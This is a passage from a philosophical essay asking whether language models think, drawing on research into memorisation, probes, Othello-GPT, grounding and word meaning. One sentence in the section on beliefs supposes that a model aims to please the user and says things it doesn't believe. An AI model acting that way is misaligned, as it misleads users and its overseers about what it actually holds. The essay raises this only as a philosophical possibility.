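where H is the length in bits of the shortest description of x given the models listed after the bar. They estimated these lengths from the probabilities that the models assigned to the text.

Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so whatever a model retains about them must be memorised. When Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on increasing amounts of random data, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a number set during training). The same kind of experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave a lower figure of about 0.8 bits, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits for factual knowledge.

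At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights could store about 3.6 trillion bits, while even the more economical table needs 10^235 entries. For real models, a more useful comparison is with their training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on about 7 terabytes of text. If their figure of 3.6 bits per weight holds at that size, the model could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly one part in 2,000. Even if the text were compressed to a tenth of its size, the model could hold only about one part in 200. When they trained models on real text, those that had filled their capacity memorised less about particular passages and began to learn reusable patterns.

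Block's machine is a counterexample to a definition, but it doesn't describe how language models work. Millière and Buckner agree that models are not literally such machines. They note that models memorise some passages word for word but also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

Showing that a model isn't a lookup table doesn't show that it thinks, since a pocket calculator isn't one either. Millière and Buckner describe a more careful sceptical view, that models interpolate, doing well on problems sufficiently like those in their training data and badly on others. Models sometimes fail when the wording of a problem changes slightly, which supports this view. To judge it, we have to look at the hardest problems models solve as well as the easy ones they get wrong.

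### What the mistakes show

Mathematics supplies some of the hardest problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites two results from that year. One is progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The other formalizes the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A computer also checked the Navier–Stokes work, so neither result depends on a human judge who could be fooled. The models could not have memorized the results, because nobody had them yet. The models may still have combined known techniques, but human mathematicians often do that too.

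Kelly and colleagues contrast these successes with failures on easy questions. Their exam has 544 questions of a kind that most people can answer. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Each family is based on a question that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, and that the researchers thought would make a failure look absurd.

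The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Part of that drop is expected, since anyone who is right 97% of the time and makes independent errors will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97^4). The same five models scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, which suggests that they usually had the ability a question required but did not use it reliably.

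These results are a weak basis for Descartes's second test. Kelly and colleagues chose their questions partly because models had failed them, and a psychologist could write a similar exam for people. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have arrowheads pointing in opposite directions, and one looks longer even to people who have just measured both. People also make predictable mistakes in logic. Since people think despite these errors, failing at something easy doesn't show that a system doesn't think.

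The mistakes do matter for what we should expect of models. Someone who can prove a new theorem can normally count mugs, but we would be wrong to assume that abilities that go together in people also go together in models.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that success is hard to interpret too. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she thinks researchers still have no good way to measure how machines think. She calls AI an "alien intelligence" because it doesn't produce answers by human mechanisms. A test designed for people may therefore not measure the same thing in a model. As a caution, she cites Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. He mostly failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he was responding to small movements that people made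 without realising it when he reached the right number.

Nobody who posed the problems knew the answers, so the models couldn't have produced the new proofs by picking up cues from the questioner, as Clever Hans did. That rules out one kind of shortcut, but it doesn't show that the models reason as people do. Mitchell's argument is strongest against the claim that their reasoning is human-like, and if Block is right about the Martians, thinking need not be human-like.

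The usual reply to Mitchell is that people also fail in systematic ways. That is fair against anyone who treats failure as proof that a system doesn't think, but each comparison between people and models has to be checked. For example, people often misreport the reasons for their own judgments, yet Zhao and colleagues found that human judges described the features guiding their choices more accurately than GPT-5 described those guiding its own, although GPT-5 made better choices.

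Mitchell suggests adapting the methods that psychologists use to study babies and animals, who can't explain how they reach an answer. Psychologists often learn how a mind works from the pattern of its mistakes, and the same approach can be useful with models. In the exam that Kelly and colleagues devised, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text. This suggests that more of the failures come from how models take in images than from what they do with the information afterwards.

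## Inner states that represent the world and can be wrong

Block's imaginary machine could chat about the weather although nothing inside it stands for rain. Many philosophers think a thinker needs what this machine lacks, which is representations, or internal states that are about something. One argument for this view comes from navigation. Someone with a mental map of a town can find a way around a closed road, while someone who has only memorised a list of turns cannot. The map seems to make it possible to think about the route.

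### What makes a state a representation

According to Millière and Buckner, theories of representation have largely converged on two conditions. An inner state must carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information to guide what it does. Millière and Buckner add that a representation must also be able to be wrong.

Philosophers usually define information in terms of probability. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a strict definition from the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which a state s carries the information that p only if P(p | s) = 1, given suitable background conditions. Looser definitions require only that s makes p more likely (P(p | s) > P(p)). Smoke over an empty forest carries information about fire in the looser sense, but nothing there uses the information, so the smoke fails the condition of use.

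Error is harder to account for. Suppose a state in a frog's brain makes it snap at flies, and bees sometimes trigger the same state. We would like to say the frog has mistaken a bee for a fly. But if the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee", and the frog has made no mistake. Requiring that the frog also use the state doesn't help, since the frog snaps at both.

The usual solution is to ask what the state is for. Frogs have it because it helped their ancestors catch flies, so when a bee triggers it, the state is wrong. We judge hearts in the same way. A heart that stops pumping blood has failed, but a stone hasn't, because pumping blood was never its function.

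Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can give a neural network's internal state a function, as evolution can for an animal's. Natural selection keeps traits that help an animal survive, much as training keeps weights that reduce errors. Mutations are random, whereas a training algorithm calculates which changes to the weights should help. They think this difference is irrelevant, since in both cases the state exists because of what it does well. That seems right, unless there is some further reason why only biological evolution can confer functions.

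Predicting the next token plausibly gives a network's states the function of tracking facts about text, such as which noun is the subject of a verb. It is less clear that it gives them the function of tracking facts about the world. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that post-training can do this. When people reward accurate answers, training keeps the states that help to produce accurate answers, and those states then have the job of getting the facts right. (Whether a system that learns from text is connected to those facts at all is a separate dispute.)

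### Catching a state in error

The experiments on singular and plural subjects cover all three conditions. Researchers use a probe to test whether the model's activity contains information about the subject's number, and they erase what the probe found to test whether the model uses that information. To test for error, they take cases where the model has picked a plural verb for a singular subject and the probe reads "plural", and they correct the activity. If the model then picks the singular verb, the wrong state probably caused the wrong word.

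The test for error can also distinguish having the wrong information from misusing the right information. If the probe had indicated "singular" while the model chose a plural verb, the model would have had the right information and misused it. Similarly, a pupil can get a sum wrong by misreading a number or by adding badly.

The experiment alone can't show that "plural" is a *mistake*. We also need a reason to think the state is supposed to track the subject of the sentence and not, say, the nearest noun. On the account of function, the state is supposed to track the subject because doing so helps the model predict verbs. Given that account, there is good evidence that language models represent grammar.

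### The network that learned Othello

Researchers have also tested whether a network trained on sequences can represent anything besides features of language such as grammar. In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. They didn't give it the rules or tell it that there was a board, yet it learned to suggest legal moves. It did equally well on games that began with an opening move they had left out of its training.

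Probes predicted from Othello-GPT's activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. This alone doesn't show that the network represented the board, because the activity might have contained only the list of moves, from which the probes had learned to work out the board. So the researchers altered the activity to change a square from one colour to the other. The network then produced moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to it. Othello-GPT therefore seems to have chosen moves using states that carried information about the board.

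In 2024, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues found that the network seemed to track the board with a "bag of heuristics", thousands of rules that each cover a narrow situation. One rule might apply only when a disc has just landed on a particular square and the next square is occupied. Some of these rules conflict, and the network combines them into a prediction that is usually right.

A collection of local rules can still produce states that represent the board, but it lacks a single general method. Networks sometimes learn one. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers the way we add hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. At first it memorised the answers it had seen and did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it had learned to place the numbers around a circle and add them as rotations, which works for any sum. It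 then dropped the memorised answers.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network that has learned the general structure of something should be able to use it for new purposes. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a test and tried it on networks trained on Othello. They gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained each network further on 100 labelled games, and looked at the labels it gave to other games. They did this 100 times with different labels. Two games can reach the same board by different moves, and a network that goes by the board should label them alike. The test has two measures:

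- respecting the board = P(same label | same board)
- distinguishing boards = 1 − P(same label | different boards)

After rescaling, 1 is a perfect score on each measure and 0 is uninformative. A transformer that had learned to play Othello scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. A transformer of the same design that had no training on the game before the labelled examples scored 0.71 and 0.84. So learning to play had not made the network rely more on the board when it learned a new task.

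The networks seem to have relied partly on which next moves were legal. When Vafa and colleagues trained them to reproduce the whole board, the networks often got squares wrong but produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. This is compatible with the earlier experiment in which flipping a square changed the moves. A network can track enough of the board for the task it was trained on without having anything it can use for a different one.

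The same test gave a more striking result with planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars. Its predictions of where the planets would go next accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in their positions. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and r is the distance between them. To find out what law the network's answers implied, they had a program search for a formula that fitted them. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance plays no part. When they ran the same search on a simple model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

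*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause. The network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. It started training with no information about which tokens stood for neighbouring positions, and it never fully learned this. Its internal activity represented a circular orbit as a blurred cloud, and a network can't work out a force that depends on distance if it represents positions only roughly.

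Liu and colleagues therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. It now learned to fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continue the curve, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. Then they limited its attention to the immediate past. Newton's laws need no more than that, because over a short time step Δt the next position is approximately

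r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_before − GM(Δt)² r_now / |r_now|³,

where r is now the planet's position measured from the star, M is the star's mass and G is the gravitational constant. The first two terms carry the planet on in a straight line at its present speed, and the last is the pull of the star. With only recent positions to go on, the network came to represent forces.

So a transformer can learn the general structure, but whether it does depends on how the data is presented and how much of the earlier data it can use. Liu and colleagues chose those settings knowing which law they hoped to find, though the settings contain very little physics. I would not conclude much about chatbots from either result, since a chatbot trained on physics textbooks can state Newton's law whether or not it would have found the law in a table of positions.

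Requiring general structure would also rule out some human thought. Kepler was certainly thinking when he predicted orbits without a law of gravity. In experiments around 1980, the psychologist Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball shot out of a curved tube. Many drew a curve, although the ball goes straight and they had spent their lives watching and throwing balls. People can think with a patchy grasp of mechanics, so a patchy grasp doesn't show that a network isn't thinking.

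### The same tests on a brain

Brains have passed similar tests. Place cells, which are neurons in the hippocampus, fire when an animal is in a particular spot, and neuroscientists can work out where a rat is from the activity of enough of them. In 2020, Nick Robinson, Michael Häusser and colleagues at University College London showed that changing this activity changes behaviour. They trained mice to run along a virtual corridor and lick for a drink at one location. When they used light to activate a few place cells for that location, the mice became more likely to lick, as if they had arrived.

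This case meets all three conditions. The cells carry information about location, the mouse uses it, and the mouse misrepresents where it is when the light activates the cells in the wrong part of the corridor. There is comparable evidence from people. When doctors treating epilepsy stimulated a brain region that responds to faces, a patient reported that the face in front of him seemed to change shape.

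Nobody seriously doubts that human brains represent things, but the evidence from inside brains is the same kind as the evidence from networks, and in some ways less complete. Researchers can read and reset every number in Othello-GPT, but they can reach only a small fraction of a mouse's brain cells. Anyone who accepts the experiment on mice has little reason to dismiss the one on subjects and verbs.

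### Thinking as prediction from a compressed model

One definition of thought based on representation is the use of a "compressed model of the world" to predict what will happen. The computer scientist Cal Newport reports in *When it Comes to AI* that the writer James Somers used this definition in a New Yorker article, "The Case That A.I. Is Thinking". Somers, who drew it partly from a book by the physicist and computer scientist Eric Baum, found that language models do something similar, but doubted that ChatGPT has an inner life.

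A model in this sense is compressed if it is much shorter than the data it accounts for. A century of a planet's daily positions fills more than 36,000 rows of a table, while an ellipse and a few other numbers reproduce most of them. Compression matters because a short rule that fits a lot of data is unlikely to fit by luck. There are 2ⁿ programs that are n bits long. If a program is wrong in at least a fraction ε of cases, the chance that it fits m random examples is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. So the chance that any such bad program fits them all is at most

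2ⁿ(1 − ε)ᵐ.

If 100-bit programs are tested on 2,000 examples, the chance that even one program that is wrong at least 5% of the time fits them all is below one in a trillion. In *What is Thought?*, Baum (2004) relies on results of this kind to argue that meaning comes from finding a compact program that works in the world. Baum's full theory requires more than Somers's definition, since it describes the mind as an *evolved* program whose compact form is in our DNA.

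The calculation also helps to explain the result with planets. It gives reason to expect success only on new examples of the same kind as the old ones, such as more orbits, and not on a different question, such as what force is acting.

Language models fit Somers's definition well. They can memorise only a small part of their training text, so they have to rely on patterns to predict the rest. But the definition is too broad. Lord Kelvin's brass tide predictor added up a modest number of regular motions to forecast the sea at a given port, so it too predicted from a compressed model. Somers could answer that a model of the tides isn't a model of the world. That would exclude the tide predictor, but it makes thinking depend on how much of the world a model covers, and language models cover a great deal.

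In his post, Newport disputes the biologist Bret Weinstein's comparison of language models to babies that eventually become conscious. He objects that a trained language model is static, uses the same network to produce every word, and has "no updatable model of its world". He is not objecting to Somers's article, which he praises, and he accepts that a fixed network can contain a lot of understanding.

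The objection works against Somers only if thinking also requires a model that can change. Even if it does, a chatbot's internal activity changes during a conversation, although its weights are fixed. If someone tells it that a meeting has moved to Thursday, it can plan around Thursday for the rest of the conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish lasting representations in the weights, which don't respond to new evidence, from temporary ones in the activity, which do. A person with severe amnesia may also soon forget new facts, but can reason with them in the meantime.

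### Is representation too easy to have?

The metal strip in an old thermostat bends as a room gets warmer. The bend carries information about the temperature, and the thermostat uses it to switch off the heating. If somebody puts a lamp under the strip, it bends even though the room is cold. The designers meant the strip to track the temperature of the room, so by their standard the bend is wrong. The thermostat seems to meet all three conditions, but it plainly doesn't think.

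A defender of the criterion could say that functions don't count when they come from a designer's intentions. That excludes an ordinary thermostat but not language models, whose states get their functions from training. It also wouldn't exclude a thermostat that learned its settings by trial and error.

Goldstein and Levinstein admit that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, may meet some of their conditions to some degree, but they reply that language models meet them to a much higher degree. This is reasonable, but it implies that representation alone doesn't distinguish thinkers from everything else. Representation may still be necessary for thought. If so, brains meet this condition, and so do language models, at least for grammar.

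We could make the criterion stricter by requiring that a system be able to use its representations "offline", to try out things that aren't happening. Millière and Buckner describe this as a stronger notion of a world model, one that can simulate possible futures and work out what would have happened under different circumstances. A thermostat can't do this, but rats apparently can, since their place cells sometimes fire in sequences that trace a route before the rat takes it. There is no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out future moves before choosing one.

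Larger models are harder to exclude. The model that represented "rabbit" before it began its line was looking ahead, though that isn't the same as comparing several futures. A model with a chain of thought can write out one approach to a problem, find that it fails, and try another. If that text actually guides the answer, it seems to count as simulation, since people do the same on paper.

Another problem with requiring simulation is that it fits working out a plan much better than it fits thinking in general. Ordinary chess programs would meet the requirement, because they try out millions of future moves. Some people with damage to the hippocampus find it very hard to imagine new scenes, yet they can follow a conversation and answer an objection. Ana's thought that she left the car unlocked needn't involve simulation either.

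### From representations to beliefs

Another stricter version of the criterion requires beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein propose testing whether a system has beliefs and desires by checking whether it has internal representations and stable dispositions to act on them. If Ana believes that the car is unlocked, she will go back and lock it, ask a neighbour to, or worry about the bag on the seat. What she does makes sense given that belief and what she wants.

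They argue that language models pass the first part. Besides Othello-GPT, they cite work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who used probes to read the locations of cities and landmarks from the activity of Llama 2, an open language model. These locations closely matched a real map. They leave open whether language models pass the second part, and consider instability the most serious reason to doubt it. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, which makes it difficult to say what the model believed.

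They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs, so differences between conversations are no more puzzling than differences between people. This fits the view that a running conversation is the right thing to compare with a person, but it doesn't help if the answers shift within a single conversation. The second is that the model has a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. That could be true, but to show it we would need a way to find out what a model believes without asking it.

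Several groups have tried to do this by training probes to tell from a model's activity whether a statement is true. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set out four conditions that an internal state should meet before we call it a belief, which Millière and Buckner summarise:

- Accuracy: it tracks what is true.
- Coherence: it is consistent across statements that are logically related.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across different subjects.
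- Use: the model relies on it in producing its output.

The probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested failed badly on coherence. After being trained on a set of statements, they did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. Suppose a probe labels both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, because it responds to the pairing of Paris with France and ignores the "not". If it always gives a statement and its negation the same label, and it labels 90% of the original statements correctly, it will label only 10% of the negations correctly. Such a probe detects something that usually goes along with truth, perhaps being the sort of sentence that appears in Wikipedia.

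This shows only that the probes didn't find beliefs. The models may still have had them, and a better probe might find them. No one has found a signal for truth in the human brain that works across all subjects, either. People also hold contradictory beliefs, and their survey answers change with the wording of the questions. We credit people with beliefs mainly because so much of what they do is consistent. Someone who believes that a bridge is closed will take another road, warn a friend, and be surprised to see a car drive across it.

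If language models lacked anything this stable, requiring stable belief would exclude them. But stable belief would be a poor requirement for thought, because people can think about things they don't believe. A mathematician may assume that there is a largest prime number in order to prove that there isn't one, and that assumption is part of the thinking even though the mathematician never believes it. The most useful evidence about belief itself would probably come from agents, because researchers can compare what they do with what they say. An agent that reports a file is missing, and believes it, should stop trying to open the file, however the user phrased the request.

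## Whether thought needs senses or contact with the world

Llama 2 learned its map of the world's cities entirely from text. Many critics see this reliance on text as the real reason that language models don't think. Their argument goes like this:

1. Thinking requires contact with the things one thinks about, either through the senses or through some other chain of causes.
2. Language models have no such contact.
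3. So language models don't think.

The objection depends on whether the critic means direct or indirect contact with the world. Nobody alive has seen Aristotle, but a long chain of people and books connects us to him, and we can think about him.

### A dictionary and an octopus

In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, and called this the symbol grounding problem. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière retell his example of someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more symbols the learner doesn't understand. A person can interpret the symbols in a computer or the words in a book, but that doesn't make them mean anything to the computer or the book.

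Harnad's solution was to tie a basic stock of symbols to perception. A system that could recognise horses and stripes could then learn what a zebra is from the description "striped horse" alone. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he distinguishes this indirect, verbal grounding from the direct kind that comes from sensing and acting. So he requires direct experience only for the basic stock, not for everything a system has a word for.

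The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that training on form alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". They define form as the marks or sounds of a language, and meaning as the relation between these and what speakers intend to communicate.

In Bender and Koller's best-known example, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail if asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it has never seen a coconut. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. Those answers count against the prediction, but the octopus might answer well without knowing that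 "coconut" stands for anything.

### A thinker with no senses

In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a man who comes into existence fully formed, floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would be certain he existed but know nothing of his body. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, notes that this man still has senses, even if he isn't using them. Chalmers replaces him with a "pure thinker", which has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. It might be a computer without inputs that does arithmetic and works out that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

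A pure thinker, one without senses, seems conceivable, and Chalmers argues that we should assume it is possible unless we find a specific reason to think otherwise. One such reason would be a discovery about the nature of thinking, like the discovery of what all gold atoms have in common. If all concepts turned out to consist partly of sensory representations, pure thinkers would be impossible even though we can imagine them. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz have defended this view of human concepts. Chalmers replies that the evidence supports it for "red" but not for "two", and that even Barsalou allows that machines might have concepts of another kind. This reply doesn't prove that pure thinkers are possible, but those who say that all thought needs senses still have to show that it does.

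A pure thinker could not think about everything. Chalmers also considers a thinker that exchanges text but has no other senses, which is closer to a language model. The table shows which concepts he thinks each could have.

| Concept | No input at all | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| two, and, cause, I | yes | yes |
| Obama, water | only through a description | yes, from other speakers |
| red, loud | only as part of a structure | only partly |
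| walking, dancing | only in theory | only partly |
| this (something perceived) | no | only for pieces of text |

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, denies that language models can learn the concept of a cause. The argument comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who holds that data about what goes with what can never settle what causes what. In church records from Murcia in Spain, rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think that droughts led both to the prayers and to the rain that followed. In Pearl's notation,

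P(rain | prayer) > P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain),

where "do" means that somebody makes the prayer happen, whatever the weather has been. The correlation alone fits the theory that prayer brings rain just as well.

Pearl's point doesn't affect pure thinkers, which could start out with the concept of a cause. It is also a weaker objection to language models than Tiehen suggests. Their training text contains people's conclusions about causes as well as correlations, and most of us learned what causes malaria from such conclusions. Tiehen could answer that a reader needs the concept of a cause to understand these conclusions. But a language model agent can also intervene for itself, such as by changing one line of a program and checking whether the error goes away.

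Among real people, those who are both deaf and blind come closest to being pure thinkers. Helen Keller, the usual example, could see and hear until she was 19 months old, but Marie Heurtin, born in France in 1885, was deaf and blind from birth. A nun taught her to communicate by touch, beginning with a sign for a small knife that Heurtin was fond of. Heurtin's case shows that a person can think and learn a language without ever having seen or heard anything. But she learned her first sign by connecting it with something she could hold, and she could also smell, taste and feel her own body move.

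Chalmers knows of nobody born without any working senses, but thinks that such a person would very probably never develop the ability to think. If so, human brains need the senses to develop thought. That doesn't show that sensing is part of thinking, since brains also need food and eating isn't part of thinking.

### Contact through other people's words

Language models may also have more contact with the world than the critics suppose. Chalmers (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Think?*, answers Bender and Koller with an example about the New York subway. A huge collection of questions and answers about getting from one station to another doesn't logically entail anything about trains, but a network of lines with stations in a certain order would explain the answers. A model that predicts them well may therefore come to represent that network. Chalmers compares this to how our experiences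 support belief in an external world without entailing it.

The same network could describe a system of pipes and valves, so something else has to make it about the subway. One candidate is the history of the words. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, take this idea from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who defended externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

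Suppose Luke has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. He texts this to a friend. It was Kurt Gödel who proved this, so Luke's message is false, but it is still about Peano. Luke's only real belief about Peano fits Gödel better, so that belief can't be what connects the name to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen say the connection comes from the community Luke learned the name from, whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anyone, because the ants would have no such connection to Peano.

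Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and a counterpart on Twin Earth could have had all the same beliefs about what they called "water", but they would still have been talking about different liquids.

If externalism is right, a model's training text is more than bare form, because its words are connected to Peano and to water through their history of use. Whether the model's own words inherit these connections depends on whether it belongs to the community of speakers, a question Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. They imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen that responds to his brainwaves. Most people would say that Izzy can write about Peano, but they may be counting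 him as a member of the community because he has a human brain.

Containing words that refer to things is not enough for thought, since the name "Peano" in a printed book refers to Peano and the book does not think. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore ask about a model's internal states. They argue that post-training can give these states the job of getting facts right, which assumes that the states already carry information about the world. They point out that this information can come through other people. Few of us have been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because of what others have said and written.

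One weakness of the appeal to post-training is that the people rating a model's answers can reward only what seems accurate to them. Training might then favour states that track the raters' beliefs about uranium, which are sometimes false. This is less of a problem when the reward depends on a test rather than a person's opinion, such as whether a program the model wrote runs.

### Pictures and robots

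Many models now take images as well as text, and some control robots. Someone who accepts the grounding argument for models limited to text could make an exception for these. Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that images alone don't provide the right connection to the world. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of such recordings. The network would connect the word "football" with the sight and sound of kicking. But that connection only links some of the network's internal states to others, and we would still have to explain what makes any of them about footballs.

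The same goes for a language model that only passes commands to a separate system that moves a robot. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language, body positions and movements together. Training keeps some of their internal states because those states help the robot to act successfully. Harnad asked for a capacity to interact with the world, and these robots have at least some of it. A critic who objects to language models only because they aren't grounded should not object to these systems. If the critic is still sure that the robots don't think, he or she must be relying on some other criterion.

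Giving a language model images improves its thinking about other subjects less than one might expect. Chalmers reports that GPT-4 did about equally well on standardised tests with and without its ability to process images. A model can even learn a good deal about colour from text. GPT-3, a 2020 model trained only on text, was given some colour names paired with the numbers that produce those colours on a screen, and could then supply suitable numbers for other names.

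It is harder to say whether images give a model the full concept of red. Text and images both reach the network as strings of numbers, and Chalmers finds it puzzling that such a small difference between them should determine whether a model has a sensory concept. If having the full concept means knowing what red looks like, the answer depends on whether models have experiences.

### Can words mean anything without intentions?

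Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept much of externalism but deny that it helps language models. In their example, Sita sees something in a window, takes it for an animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else assumes she means that. They think most people would still call her statement false, because she meant the animal. So her intention helps determine what her words mean.

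In their view, all words need such intentions, because any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages. The intentions needn't be conscious. It is enough that Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment, and that her concept for the animal led her to speak.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has nothing comparable to the implicit intention they attribute to Sita, partly because it encodes "bat" as the same vector whatever the word means. But the vector is the same only when the word enters the network. As with "Jordan", attention then adjusts the vector to the words before it, so a bat in a cave and a cricketer's bat can end up with different vectors. If that difference guides what the model writes next, the model has something close to Sita's implicit intention. Researchers could test whether it does by changing the vector.

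Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that vectors, like marks, could be interpreted in endlessly many ways. The same is true of patterns of firing in Sita's brain, so something must give those patterns one meaning rather than another. The question is whether anything does the same for a model's states, and Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of training is one attempt to show that something does.

Another dispute is about whether models can borrow words from people. Kripke remarked that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. To borrow a name, one has to intend to use it as others do, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that models can't intend this. Millière and Buckner describe two replies. Koch argues that a model's design can replace the intention, because developers build models to continue past patterns of use. Pepp argues that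 mechanical repetition is enough to borrow a name.

But repetition can't explain everything, because models also seem to name new things, such as parts of a picture they have just made out of typed characters. Lederman and Mahowald suggest attributing intentions to models if that gives the most workable explanation of the models' behavior.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that models respond only to statistics. They imagine a community that writes the same sentences as we do, equally often, but means something completely different by them. A model trained on that community's text would have the same weights as one trained on ours. This is true, but Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment has the same structure, since two people share all their beliefs about "water" but refer to different liquids. Putnam concluded that meaning depends partly on one's surroundings, not that both people were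 talking nonsense.

Their most worrying objection also applies to the pure thinker. They argue that "and" has no meaning in a model's output, even if the model uses it exactly as logic requires. A circuit whose lamp lights only when two switches are both on follows the same pattern, but the lamp doesn't mean "and". The pattern amounts to "and" only if the things it connects can be true or false. A pure thinker has no history of contact with anything that could make its states capable of being true or false, so Chalmers needs another way to explain how they can be. A language model at least has its training and the history of its words.

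### A limit on thought, or a bar to it

People blind from birth don't have the full concept of red, but nobody doubts that they think. Lacking one sense limits what a person can think about, or how fully they can think about it. This doesn't show that a thinker could lack every sense, because blind people have other senses. But language models receive text, which connects them to other people's experience much as Aristotle's writing connects us to his.

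The grounding argument therefore gives little reason to deny that a model is thinking when it proves a theorem about prime numbers, since mathematicians don't perceive prime numbers either. The argument is stronger when the subject is something in front of a particular person. If someone asks a text-only model whether "this mushroom" is safe to eat, the model can think about the mushroom only through the person's description, and it can't check for details the person leaves out, such as white gills.

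## Concepts that recombine, and whether thought is separate from language

Someone who worries that a mushroom has white gills is combining the concepts "mushroom" and "white", and could use either in other thoughts, such as that a mushroom has a red cap or that a cup has a white handle. Many philosophers think that something counts as a thought only if its parts can be reused this way.

### The generality constraint

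In 1982, the philosopher Gareth Evans turned this idea into a requirement called the generality constraint. Under this constraint, anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. If Ana can think that the car is unlocked and that the shed is damp, she can also think that the car is damp, whether or not she believes it.

Evans's reason was that thinking that the car is unlocked draws on two abilities, thinking about the car and thinking of things as unlocked. If a creature could have this thought but no other thought about the car, and could not think of anything else as unlocked, we would have no grounds for saying that one aspect of its state was about the car and another about being unlocked. The state would be more like a warning light on a dashboard. A tourist who has memorised "The soup is cold" and "The train is late" is in a similar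 position if he can't work out how to say that the train is cold.

This criterion has support independent of the debate about large language models, since Evans was writing about human thought long before they existed. But *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (2011) notes that philosophers disagree about its exact form. Evans limited it to properties that suit their subjects, so it doesn't require anyone to be able to think that Caesar is a prime number. Others drop the limit because people can draw conclusions even from absurd sentences. For example, if Caesar is a prime number, he isn't divisible by four. By contrast, *The Generality of Particular Thought* defends only a weak version of the criterion.

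### A language of thought

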